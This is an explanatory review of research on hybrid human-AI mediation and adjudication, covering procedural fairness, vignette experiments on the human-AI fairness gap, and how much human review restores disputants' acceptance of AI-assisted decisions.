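# Human Oversight and Hybrid Human-AI Mediation: Effects on Disputants' Acceptance

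## What is hybrid human-AI mediation, and what counts as accepting it?

In hybrid human-AI mediation, a human mediator and an AI system share the work of the neutral third party in a dispute. A mediator helps the people in conflict (the disputants) talk and finds out what each side needs. According to guidance from UNCITRAL (2021), the United Nations commission on international trade law, the disputants are usually free to end a mediation at any time. The mediator may recommend terms if they ask, but cannot impose a settlement.

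In adjudication, by contrast, a judge or an arbitrator (in effect a private judge whom the parties agree to use) hears both sides and issues a binding ruling. *Mediation*, a guide from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), points out that a party to an arbitration therefore has to convince the tribunal, while a party to a mediation has to convince the other side. In what WIPO calls facilitative mediation, the mediator only helps the two sides understand each other. An evaluative mediator also gives an assessment of the dispute and can sound much like a judge, but the parties remain free to ignore that assessment.

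Disputants lose that freedom once they sign, because a signed settlement is a contract that a court can enforce. They may also have agreed by contract to binding arbitration if mediation fails within a set time (WIPO recommends 60 or 90 days), so a disputant who rejects a proposal may get an arbitrator's ruling instead.

### Five ways to divide the work

Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin, two early writers on online dispute resolution, called technology the "fourth party", which either supports or replaces the human third party. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* (Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy) lists several ways scholars have sorted the uses of AI, including by stage of the process, legal task and extent of human involvement. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) presents an experimental platform, built on the language model GPT-4, that can support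 the parties, support a human mediator or reply to the parties by itself. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same platform to test how well a model chooses and words a mediator's interventions. Because there are many possibilities between supporting and replacing a human mediator, a finer scale of five steps helps with questions about human oversight. An invented dispute can illustrate the steps.

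A tenant moves out after two years. The landlord keeps her whole $1,800 deposit, citing a stained carpet and walls that need repainting. She says that the stain was there when she moved in and that the paint had simply aged. Both agree to try mediation before going to court.

A human mediator working alone telephones the landlord and the tenant and asks for photographs and the move-in checklist. The mediator learns that the landlord cares far more about the carpet than the walls, and that the tenant needs cash by Friday for her next deposit. The mediator then proposes that the landlord return $1,100 by Thursday. Only the two disputants have to approve the proposal, which they do by signing it.

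A mediator can prepare with AI by feeding the messages and photographs into a program, which returns a timeline and a list of points to raise. The mediator still asks the questions, chooses the figure and answers for it, and only the disputants' approval counts. The tenant might never notice the software. AI can also ask the early questions during preparation. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students preparing for a simulated quarrel between roommates talked for eight to ten minutes with either an AI or a human mediator.

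When AI drafts and a human reviews, the tenant and the landlord each type their account into a chat window, and the program asks follow-up questions. It then drafts a proposal of $1,150 with half a page of reasons, which the mediator must approve before either of them sees it. The value of that approval depends on review intensity, meaning how thoroughly the mediator examines the case and the draft. One mediator opens the checklist, finds that the stain was noted on the day the tenant moved in, and raises the figure to $1,500. Another clicks "approve" after twenty seconds. The tenant reads "reviewed by a mediator" in both cases. If nearly all approvals take twenty seconds and change nothing, the mediator's role is nominal human involvement, which exists in form but rarely alters an outcome.

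*AI Mediation*, an article from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes a real dispute that Myer Sankary mediated over a terminated lease. The landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. Sankary asked ChatGPT what number to propose. It recommended $275,000, which he thought was more than the guarantor would pay. The parties then got past the impasse on their own, apparently helped by their scepticism about the chatbot.

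When AI runs the process with a human on call, the program questions the disputants and sends its proposals directly to them. A mediator steps in only if a disputant asks for one or the talks stall, so nobody except the disputants has to approve a proposal. Online commerce used a similar arrangement before language models came along. Bloomberg BNA's *Modria and the Future of Dispute Resolution* describes a platform, Modria, whose software first gathered the facts and suggested solutions. A neutral person stepped in only if that failed, and arbitration was the last step. According to the company, the "vast majority" of claims settled before any human took part. If so, the procedure was hybrid by design but fully automated for most of the people who used it.

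When AI mediates without a human mediator, only the tenant and the landlord have to approve a proposal. The program asks the tenant about the carpet, proposes $1,150, and may propose $1,250 if she objects. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists a project on this "vanishing third party" in both courts and informal processes. The tenant can reject a proposal in mediation, but a court ruling made by AI alone would bind her.

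### Why disputants care about procedure

In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to simple, non-binding arbitration hearings. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reports that few of these cases had been going to trial anyway, and that the hearings mostly drew people away from private settlement, which fell from 92% to 45%. In surveys, the reason litigants gave most often was that they wanted to tell their side of the story, and they rated this above winning or keeping costs down.

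Researchers have tried to explain behaviour like this by studying procedural fairness, meaning how fair people think a process is, apart from its outcome. This research began in the 1970s with the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, who distinguished two kinds of control that disputants can have. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* defines process control as control over the opportunity to present evidence, and decision control as control over the final decision. People who bargain without a third party keep both. In an adversarial trial they give up control of the decision but still present their case, while in mediation they give up some control of the process but keep the decision. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued process control because it improved their chances when somebody else made the decision. MacCoun judges that their findings have held up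 better than this explanation.

From the late 1980s, the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered another explanation: people judge where they stand in a group by how an authority treats them. *Procedural Context and Culture* (Lind, Tyler and Huo, 1997) lists three things people look for: recognition of their status (in practice, politeness and respect), signs that the third party means well, and neutrality. Voice, the chance to be heard, can therefore matter even to someone who doubts that it will change the result.

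The two theories predict different things for the tenant. If she mainly wants control, a program that accepts all the photographs and text she submits may serve her as well as a person would. If she wants recognition, it may matter a great deal who or what provides it. Some of that respect can also come from the landlord. *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2016) includes the abstract of a study of legal negotiation in which courteous behaviour by the two negotiators counted for more than voice, trust or neutrality.

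Another reason to want a person overseeing the machine is that machines make mistakes. Gerald Leventhal's older list of fairness criteria includes correctability, which means having some way to correct an unfair or inaccurate decision. Tyler interviewed 652 Chicago residents about their recent dealings with the police or the courts, and the opportunity to correct errors was one of seven factors that independently shaped whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly.

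Perceived fairness also affects what people do. MacCoun reports data from non-binding arbitration in US federal courts in nine states, where litigants could reject the award and go to trial. Their decisions to accept were more closely tied to how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of .47) than to the size of the award (.20). In a Californian survey by Tyler and Yuen Huo, the perceived trustworthiness of an authority predicted acceptance of its decisions (.46) much more strongly than compliance with them (.12). Their explanation is that people also comply out of fear of punishment. MacCoun also cites a study by Long that found procedural effects on compliance with mediated outcomes.

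Procedural fairness seems to affect acceptance partly through perceived legitimacy, the belief that an authority has a right to obedience. In one American survey, procedural fairness correlated with legitimacy at .42, and legitimacy correlated with the acceptance of policies at .15. If fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the correlation between fairness and acceptance should be about .42 × .15 ≈ .06, and in the survey it was .05. But the same correlations could arise if people who already regard an authority as legitimate are more likely to see its procedures as fair. MacCoun thinks that causation almost surely runs both ways. Against this background, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia worry in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that AI judges could weaken compliance with the law if people see their proceedings as less fair than a human judge's, a difference they call the human-AI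 fairness gap.

### Four things a study can measure

Researchers use "acceptance" to mean several things. Many ask people to rate how fairly a dispute was handled, for example on a scale from one to seven. Others ask about trust in the mediator, as *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* did on a five-point scale. A third measure is willingness to enter a process, which has to come before anyone has seen a proposal. Choi, in *Using AI in My Disputes?*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 152 about whether potential clients would accept a mediator who uses AI. A fourth measure is willingness to sign a proposed settlement.

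A disputant's opinion of the process may not match her decision about the settlement. The tenant might rate an AI-run process as unfair and sign anyway, because she would rather have $1,150 tomorrow than wait four months for a court date. Or she might trust the program completely and still refuse to sign, because her brother got his whole deposit back. In an experiment with 1,000 participants that Park presented at the ALSA (2025) conference, participants often judged AI-generated settlement plans fairer and more accurate than plans drafted by humans, but the use of AI made no significant difference to their willingness to accept the plan.

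It also matters when acceptance is measured. MacCoun describes research by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people choosing a procedure in advance cared about getting the best outcome, while people looking back on one judged it by how well they had been treated. A survey of would-be clients and a questionnaire after the session may therefore measure different concerns, even if the wording is identical. Checking compliance, such as whether the landlord went on to pay, requires a follow-up because none of the four measures covers it.

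### What a vignette experiment can and cannot show

Much of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people rate a case after reading a description that the researcher varies at random. Researchers have used this method since the field began, and *Just a Thought?* describes an early example by Thibaut and Walker about a choice among designs for an advertising competition. They varied whether time was short, whether the participant was competing with the other party for money, and whether there was a standard for the decision. They then asked participants, among other things, how much control they wanted over the decision.

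A vignette about the deposit would work in the same way. Six hundred people read one page about the carpet and the $1,150 proposal. At the end, a third of them read that a mediator wrote the proposal, a third that an AI program wrote it, and a third that an AI program wrote it and a mediator reviewed it. Each person gets one of these endings at random, so the three groups should be alike on average in age, temper and experience of landlords. If their fairness ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the ending caused the difference. Few other methods isolate the effect of a human reviewer as cleanly or as cheaply.

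But the readers have lost no deposit and are not angry with anybody, and ticking "I would accept this proposal" has no consequences for them. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy remark that studies in this area often describe the AI tool vaguely, and that much of the research came before advanced language models, so two readers of the same page may picture very different machines. The most awkward limit for research on oversight is that no review takes place. Participants read that a mediator reviewed the draft, and they believe it. The experiment measures their reaction to that sentence, which would be the same however long a real mediator had spent on the file.

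MacCoun defends artificial experiments by arguing that doubts about whether their results carry over to real life do not prove that they fail to. MacCoun also points to decades of field studies that confirmed the basic findings on procedural fairness. Those studies concerned human authorities, so they lend only indirect support to vignettes about machines. Experiments in which people argue with each other are closer to real life. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) assigned disputing participants an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator, and could observe what the mediators wrote and how the disputants' emotions changed.

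Researchers therefore need to find out whether adding a human to an AI-run process restores any acceptance lost by using AI, and how much the human has to do to restore it. They also need to find out whether disputants who accept such a process know what the human did. A story MacCoun tells from before this software existed shows why that second question is separate. At a settlement conference, the lawyers in an injury case agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that she might refuse because she badly wanted to appear before a judge. The judge put on a robe, brought her into an empty courtroom and let her give her account from the witness stand. She then agreed to the settlement. She may have wanted only a hearing, or she may also have believed that what she said could still affect the terms. A mediator's name under an AI-generated proposal can leave the same doubt about what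 disputants think the human's role is. When an organisation uses a nominal human role to make a flawed automated process look legitimate, this is called human-washing.

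## What do people find missing when no human decides?

Chen and colleagues studied what people miss when a machine decides alone, which affects what a human reviewer can restore. They ran two vignette experiments with American adults, one in September 2020 (1,710 people) and one in March 2021 (5,086 people). In both, participants read about a 25-year-old named John Smith who loses his case, then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

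### The fairness gap in three legal cases

In the first experiment, each participant read one of three cases. In one, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera because he sees a smudge on the lens, and the seller's terms require arbitration. In another, police find four pounds of marijuana in his car and he asks for bail. In the third, he has pleaded guilty to manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack while he was robbing her, and he asks for a lighter sentence. John is denied his request in every case, and in the manslaughter case he receives the maximum sentence of fifteen years.

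Chen and colleagues randomly varied three features. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. In hearings with an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm used the hearing to assess his credibility and emotions. The reasoning was either interpretable (a flowchart from which anyone could work out how much each factor counted) or too complex to describe in simple terms.

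Ratings averaged 0.466 points lower for the algorithm than for the human. This gap did not differ significantly between the cases, although sentencing calls for moral judgement, unlike a dispute over a smudged camera lens. The kind of case affected ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. Ratings averaged about 3.6 for a human arbitrator in the camera dispute and about 4.2 for an algorithm deciding on bail. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, but the cases differ in too many ways to be sure.

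The second experiment used only the bail case and found a gap of 0.578 between the human and the algorithm. A hearing raised ratings by 0.287 and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.295, for a total of 0.582. An algorithm that offers both should therefore score about as well as a human who offers neither, and Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between those two versions. They call this "algorithmic offsetting".

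Hearings and explanations can offset an algorithm's disadvantage, but the gap remains when a human judge provides them too. A hearing added 0.355 points for the human and 0.226 for the algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was 0.516 points when neither gave a hearing and 0.645 when both did. Offsetting therefore helps only where the human alternative is fairly poor, which may be common, since plenty of human decisions come without a hearing or a clear explanation.

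### What explains the gap?

Participants also estimated how often the decision-maker was right, from 0 to 100. They rated whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments. Chen and colleagues then used mediation analysis, a statistical method unrelated to dispute mediation, to estimate how much of the gap each belief accounted for.

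| Belief about the decision-maker | Points of the gap | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.174 | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | 0.162 | 27.3% |
| Understanding of John's perspective | 0.071 | 12.0% |
| John's opportunity to voice his arguments | 0.012 | 2.0% |
| Remainder, if the shares can be added up | 0.175 | 29.4% |

An example with invented numbers shows roughly how such a figure arises. Suppose people think the judge is right 66 times in 100 and the algorithm 60 times. Suppose also that, among people who read about the same decision-maker, each extra decision in 100 they think is correct goes with a fairness rating 0.03 points higher. Perceived accuracy would then account for 6 × 0.03 = 0.18 points of the gap in fairness ratings.

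A belief gets a small share if it has little to do with fairness or if it hardly differs between the human and the algorithm. The second reason probably explains the 2% for voice. Hearings raised the ratings of both, so participants cared whether John could speak. But the algorithm held hearings as often as the human did, so they probably thought he had about the same chance to speak to either.

The larger shares are uncertain for a different reason. Chen and colleagues assigned the decision-maker at random but could not assign people's beliefs, so the breakdown is correct only if nothing else drives both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. They call this assumption strong and impossible to verify. They adjusted for trust in legal authorities, since a distrustful person might give low ratings on every question. But participants rated fairness before they estimated accuracy, so some may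 have disliked the algorithm first and then given it a low accuracy estimate to match. The breakdown suggests that doubts about accuracy are worth investigating, but it does not show that proving a machine accurate would remove 29% of the gap.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) varied accuracy directly in an experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Each made eight choices between two systems for screening applications. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the human's role varied independently of that error rate. Having a human decide raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. If people wanted a human only to reduce errors, they should have had little reason to prefer one when the error rate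 was the same, though some may not have believed the stated rate.

Wang and colleagues also offered some applicants the right to have a human review a rejection. The value of this right stayed almost the same across the three error rates, though it should have risen with the number of wrongful rejections if its purpose were to correct them. They could not show the same stability for human involvement in the original decision, but they also found no support for the idea that its value rises with errors. The study tested on-screen choices about hiring, not disputes, but its results make it hard to believe that people value human involvement only for its accuracy.

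### Reasons for the individual case

An automated decision might also seem unfair because nobody appears to have considered the particular person. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested whether giving individual reasons helps. The study recruited 4,250 people to match the German population on age, gender and education. Each participant read three official refusal letters, addressed to an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother looking for a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree in psychology.

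Some letters gave no reasons. Others mentioned only "the applicable regulations" or stated the general rule. The most informative letters also explained either why the rule led to a refusal in this case or what would have changed the result. For instance, the mother might read that the daycare centres she had chosen were full, or that she could have had a place further from home.

When decisions came with no reasons or only general ones, human decisions scored more than 0.47 points higher than automated ones on a seven-point scale. With individual reasons, the difference fell to about 0.2 points. It almost vanished in the university case (0.06 to 0.08 points) but remained noticeable in the daycare case (0.26 to 0.36). In the asylum case it was about 0.2 and no longer statistically significant, which is weaker evidence that the difference disappeared than the near-zero result in the university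 case.

Explaining why the rule led to a refusal raised ratings by 1.22 points for automated decisions and 0.82 for human ones, which narrowed the gap between them. Unlike in the American bail experiment, this comparison was on equal terms, because both kinds of letter gave the same reasons. The results probably differed partly because the Americans read only that the algorithm's reasoning was easy to follow, whereas the Germans read the reasoning itself. Individual reasons also let readers check whether a decision is correct, so the Bonn results fit a concern about accuracy as well as a wish for individual attention.

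The only sign of a human in this experiment was a signature. One version of each letter ended with "Yours sincerely, Meyer", while the other carried a notice that the decision was fully automatic, "without human involvement". Participants learned nothing about what Meyer had done, yet the signed letters scored higher. The signature may have raised the scores or the notice may have lowered them, and the design cannot separate the two effects.

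Even a reference to "the applicable regulations", which explains nothing, raised ratings by 0.39 points in signed letters and 0.30 in automated ones. Good reasons mattered more than a signature. Automated letters with individual reasons averaged between 3.7 and 3.9, compared with 3.2 for signed letters with no reasons.

### When people mind less, or prefer the machine

Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, asked 1,384 people in Japan who should decide each of 46 disputes, each described in a single sentence, on a scale from 1 ("definitely AI") to 4 ("definitely human"). Divorce averaged 3.06 and child custody 3.00, while a crash caused by running a red light averaged 2.46 and an online scam 2.48. The answers fell into two overlapping groups. Interpersonal disputes, such as family conflicts and violence, averaged 2.89. Institutional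 disputes, such as those over patents, contracts and regulations, averaged 2.65. The tenant's deposit would probably belong with the institutional disputes, since it involves a contract.

Fujita and Watamura suggest that people see a divorce as a unique situation that calls for empathy, and a patent dispute as a matter of applying rules consistently, which suits a machine. They acknowledge that they have not established this mechanism, and that emotional reactions or moral intuitions could produce the same pattern. The American experiment does not show this pattern, since the gap was similar whether a camera or a prison sentence was at stake. But each American rated the fairness of a single case, while the Japanese participants chose between human and AI 46 times in a row, which may have made them think harder about how the disputes differed.

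A second study, with 596 people, used a scale from 1 to 5 with "neither" as the middle answer. Average answers leaned towards AI (below 3) in 43 of the 46 disputes, and towards a human only for divorce, custody and helping someone to commit suicide. Fujita and Watamura treat 2.5 as the midpoint, which makes the answers look less favourable to AI than they were. But they also excluded two thirds of their recruits for failing attention or comprehension checks, and the people who remained may have been unusually comfortable with technology.

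Other studies found people who preferred the machine. Henning and Langenbach list examples from traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy conclude from their review that people tend to value algorithms for consistency, accuracy and impartiality, and humans for empathy and discretion. They cite a study of Chinese justice in which 87.7% of respondents, including some who preferred human judges, expected machine learning to make legal outcomes more certain. They also describe a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, in which people who disagreed on divisive issues preferred AI-written statements of their common ground to those written by trained humans.

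The stage of a case can also matter. *Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) examined which parts of a judge's work people would accept a machine doing. According to Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, people viewed algorithms more favourably than humans early in a case and less favourably later.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an American study by Kim and Peng that found a general aversion to AI judges but more approval among racial and ethnic minorities than among the majority. People who expect a human judge to be biased against them may feel they lose less when no human decides.

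### Four things a human could restore

Most obviously, people may want a human to catch the machine's mistakes. Doubts about accuracy made up the largest share in the American breakdown, but job seekers preferred a human even when the error rate was the same.

People may also want someone to pay attention to their own case. The shares for thoroughness and understanding fit this explanation, as do the Bonn letters and the Japanese answers about families. If it is right, a human reviewer may not always be necessary, because an automated letter that gives good reasons specific to the person's case can supply some of what is missing.

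Or people may want someone to hold responsible. The mother who lost the daycare place could phone Meyer and make a complaint that might get Meyer into trouble. None of these experiments measured how much this matters, but it could account for part of the 29% that the American breakdown leaves unexplained.

Finally, people may feel that only a human has the right to decide such things, however well a machine does it. One result of the hiring experiment may reflect this. Having a human decide every case with AI suggestions raised a system's chance of being chosen by 29 percentage points. The increase was still 26 points when the AI screened out some applicants before a human saw them and the human decided among the rest. The job seekers may have overlooked the fact that they could be screened out this way, or they may have valued having a human in charge even if that human never saw their application.

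These explanations lead to different predictions when the tenant knows that a mediator spent twenty seconds on the AI's draft and clicked "approve".

| What she mainly misses | Does the glance make the process seem fairer to her? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hardly, since twenty seconds would reveal only a glaring mistake |
| Attention to her case | No, and it may annoy her that a person was available and did not read her messages |
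| Someone to hold responsible | Yes, if the mediator really has to answer for the proposal |
| Human authority as such | Yes, because a person still had the power to approve or reject the draft |

A participant who reads only "reviewed by a mediator" may well imagine a careful review, and all four explanations then predict that she will find the process fairer. Researchers therefore cannot tell these explanations apart with an experiment that mentions a human reviewer but doesn't describe the review. They would have to tell participants how closely the reviewer looked at the case, whether the reviewer could change the outcome, and whether the reviewer had to answer for it.

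## Does human review make an AI decision seem as fair as a human one?

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decisions were made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. Participants rated the algorithm as less fair than the human, as in the 2022 experiments by Chen and colleagues. The hybrid procedure eliminated this gap even when the human's scrutiny was minimal, though among Black liberals it closed only part of the gap.

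Hermstrüwer outlined the design in the summary of a University of Hong Kong talk, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026). The human judge conducted either a thorough or a brief review, both in the court that used AI and in the court that did not. Without the court that used no AI, a low rating for a hurried reviewer could simply mean that people dislike hurried judges.

A brief human review adds little accuracy or attention to the individual case, so the 2026 result suggests that people object to a machine deciding alone mainly because no human takes responsibility for the decision or has authority over it.

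But participants may also have given little weight to the word "brief", because each read about only one review and had nothing to compare it with. Similarly, someone who hears that a doctor spent eight minutes reading a scan can't judge whether that was brief unless they know how long it usually takes. Real disputants often lack a comparison too, because they see only their own case. People who rate a brief review as highly as a thorough one might still choose the thorough one if offered both. Chen and colleagues warn that their result raises the risk of human-washing.

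### How much of the gap does a reviewer close?

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) had already tested two levels of human involvement. They recruited 1,598 Americans through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked each to rate three procedures. In one, the police decide where in a city to search everybody for weapons. In another, a school admissions board decides whether to accept an applicant. In the third, an immigration authority decides where to settle a refugee, based on the refugee's chance of finding work there. Participants did not learn how any case turned out.

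Each participant read about one division of work, which stayed the same in all three situations. With high human involvement, the algorithm gave its assessment, but the human also fully analysed every case. With low involvement, the decision would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone", and the human analysed the material in only some cases. The human had discretion over the decision at both levels. Other participants read about a human working without an algorithm, or an algorithm that no human could override. The average fairness ratings, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), were as follows.

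| Who decides | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human with algorithm, high involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Human with algorithm, low involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

The share of the gap that a hybrid procedure closes is its lead over the algorithm divided by the human's lead over the algorithm. For low involvement, this is (4.84 − 4.64) ÷ (4.89 − 4.64) = 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 80%. High involvement more than closed the gap, scoring 0.31 points above the human alone.

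Low involvement closed 80% of the gap overall, but the share varied widely across the three situations. In school admissions, where the gap was widest at 0.45 points, low involvement closed only 0.16 points of it, or 36%, and the human board's remaining lead was statistically significant. In refugee placement, low involvement closed 79% of a smaller gap. In policing, there was almost no gap to close because participants rated a police officer no higher than an algorithm, yet low involvement still scored 0.24 points above the algorithm. Including policing therefore inflates the overall share, because it raises the average gain from low involvement without widening the average gap. For schools and refugee placement alone, the share is about 53%.

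Averaging across sentencing, bail and arbitration could hide similar differences in the 2026 experiments. Arbitration is the most relevant of the three to private disputes such as the tenant's, and its results may differ from those of the criminal cases. In the 2022 experiments, participants gave fairly low ratings even to a human arbitrator, so adding a human reviewer may raise ratings less in arbitration than in a criminal court.

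The 80% is also imprecise. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach had about 400 people in each group and assumed that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.55 points. On those figures, the true difference between low involvement and a human alone could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.25 points in the human's favour to 0.15 points in the hybrid's. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that low involvement is rated above an algorithm alone (p = .031). Low involvement did not differ significantly from a human alone, but the experiment cannot show whether it closes the whole gap between the algorithm and the human or only a small part of it.

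All of these effects are small. If we picked one person who read about a human deciding alone and one who read about an algorithm, the first would give the higher rating about 54 times in 100, with ties split evenly. For high involvement against the algorithm, the largest difference in the experiment, the figure is only about 59 in 100. Every procedure also averaged above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants found none of them clearly unfair. The gap of 0.25 points is about half as large as the gaps in the 2022 experiments. One possible reason is that the 2022 participants read about a man who had lost his case, while these participants judged a procedure without knowing its results.

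Three other studies also found little difference between a human alone and a human with AI. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both together. People rated the AI's decisions significantly less fair, both in procedure and in how they treated the person concerned, but viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between hybrid and human decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also describe a 2018 study by Simmons, in which 600 participants rated bail decisions as equally fair whether or not the judge had help from a "computer program". In Nagtegaal's study of public employees, hybrid decisions scored between human and algorithmic ones but did not differ significantly from human ones.

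### Accuracy explains the bonus but not the gap

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants how accurately each procedure would predict crime, graduation or employment. High human involvement again scored highest, at 5.20 out of 7, followed by low involvement at 5.01, a human alone at 4.90 and an algorithm alone at 4.83.

Participants expected the algorithm to be almost as accurate as the human, and the small difference could be due to chance, so expected accuracy cannot explain why they found the algorithm less fair. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted the fairness ratings for perceived accuracy, the algorithm's disadvantage stayed about the same size. This result agrees with the hiring experiment but differs from the 2022 experiments, where doubts about accuracy accounted for the largest share of the fairness gap.

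Accuracy did help explain why high involvement scored better than a human alone. Participants apparently thought that combining a human's analysis with an algorithm's would produce a better prediction than either alone. After adjustment for accuracy, the advantage of high involvement over the human was only marginally significant (p = .063).

The adjustment also changed the result for low human involvement. Before it, participants rated low involvement about as fair as a human deciding alone. Among people who expected the same accuracy, low involvement was rated less fair than the human, although this difference was also only marginally significant (p = .067). Some participants may have disliked how little the human did but forgiven it because they expected the algorithm to be accurate. If so, people might approve of low involvement much less once they learn that the algorithm makes mistakes.

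As in the 2022 experiments, participants rated fairness before they rated accuracy, so the role of accuracy is uncertain. With that reservation, the results suggest that having a human in charge makes up for most of what people find lacking in an algorithm, and that a careful human can make the decision seem fairer still by making it seem more reliable.

### Why did thorough review help in 2023 but not in 2026?

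In both the 2023 and 2026 experiments, a human who did fairly little was rated about as highly as a human working without AI. In 2023, moving from low to high human involvement raised the average rating by 0.36 points, more than the difference in ratings between a human and an algorithm. But in 2026, ratings did not depend on how thorough the review was.

The descriptions of the human's work may explain this. Low involvement in 2023 meant that nobody analysed most of the cases, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the school applicant would probably get no human assessment. The judge in the 2026 experiments reviewed the case, but only briefly. If people want a human to look at every case but do not much care how long it takes, they would rate low involvement lower in 2023 and accept the brief review in 2026.

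The descriptions of the more careful human may also have had different effects. In the 2023 study, high involvement meant that the human would do a separate analysis from the start. A judge who thoroughly reviews a recommendation may seem only to check someone else's work, which adds less new information. The 2023 accuracy ratings fit this explanation, since participants expected the most accurate predictions when the human and the algorithm each did a full analysis.

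The human's job may matter too. A judge has a public duty to be impartial, so people may assume that even a judge's quick look is serious. They may not assume this about a police officer who chooses where to search people. But distrust of the police cannot be the main reason thoroughness mattered in 2023, because high involvement added more over low involvement in school admissions (0.43 points) and refugee placement (0.35) than in policing (0.28).

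An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the judge and the case the same and independently varying how many cases the judge reviews (all or one in five) and how long each review takes (one minute or one hour). If people care mostly about whether somebody looked at their case, the share of cases reviewed should affect the ratings far more than the time spent on each.

The answer matters because, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out, a human with high involvement still does all the work that the algorithm does. A court that adopted AI to save time would have to give up most of that saving to gain the extra 0.36 points. If a short look at every case is enough, the court could keep most of the saving.

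### A judge who defers completely

People do react when a judge leaves the whole decision to an AI tool. In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) surveyed 1,800 Americans, half about bail and half about sentencing. Every participant read about a human judge who either relied only on expertise, consulted an AI tool but also used expertise, or relied fully on the tool.

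On a five-point scale of procedural fairness, the judge using expertise alone averaged 3.44, the judge using both expertise and AI averaged 3.35, and the judge relying fully on AI averaged 3.21. All of these differences were statistically significant. Compared with expertise alone, the rating was 0.23 points lower when the judge relied fully on AI but 0.09 points lower when the judge used both, so using both avoided 61% of the drop. For legitimacy, the averages were 3.32, 3.24 and 3.14, so using both avoided 56% of the drop. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 80% from 2023, because Fine and colleagues compared the hybrid with a judge who relied fully on AI instead of an algorithm acting alone.

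The fairness scale probably understates how strongly people reacted. Three of its four questions were about judges in general, such as whether they "seldom consider the views of all sides", and only one was about the judge in the story. Reading a page about a single judge is unlikely to change many people's opinion of the whole profession.

Fine and colleagues also asked participants to choose words that fitted the story, and counted each positive word (such as "honesty") as 1 and each negative word (such as "biased") as −1. The judge using expertise alone scored 7.20, the judge using both expertise and AI scored 5.59, and the judge who relied fully on AI scored 1.41. The difference between the highest and lowest scores was about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 on the fairness scale. The judge who relied fully on AI scored lower in sentencing (0.81) than in bail (2.08).

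These results limit what we can conclude from the 2026 experiments. A brief review may be enough, but having a judge present does not make up for openly leaving the whole decision to AI. Fine and colleagues also found that people preferred a judge who did not use AI to one who combined AI with expertise, so in their study human involvement did not fully remove the disadvantage of using AI.

One participant in their survey accepted AI for bail decisions as long as judges' "own expertise and thoughts are the main reasonings for their decisions". That condition requires more than a brief review. In the vignette where the judge used both AI and their own expertise, participants weren't told which carried more weight, and some may have assumed that the AI did.

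### Race and politics

Across the 2026 experiments, the hybrid procedure closed the fairness gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. Earlier summaries describe the racial difference differently. A seminar summary from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics, ACLE (2025), covering more than 4,800 observations, reported that the gap persisted among Black participants but was significantly smaller than among White participants. The University of Hong Kong summary, covering more than 7,400 observations, emphasised that Black participants rated the hybrid court as less fair than White participants did.

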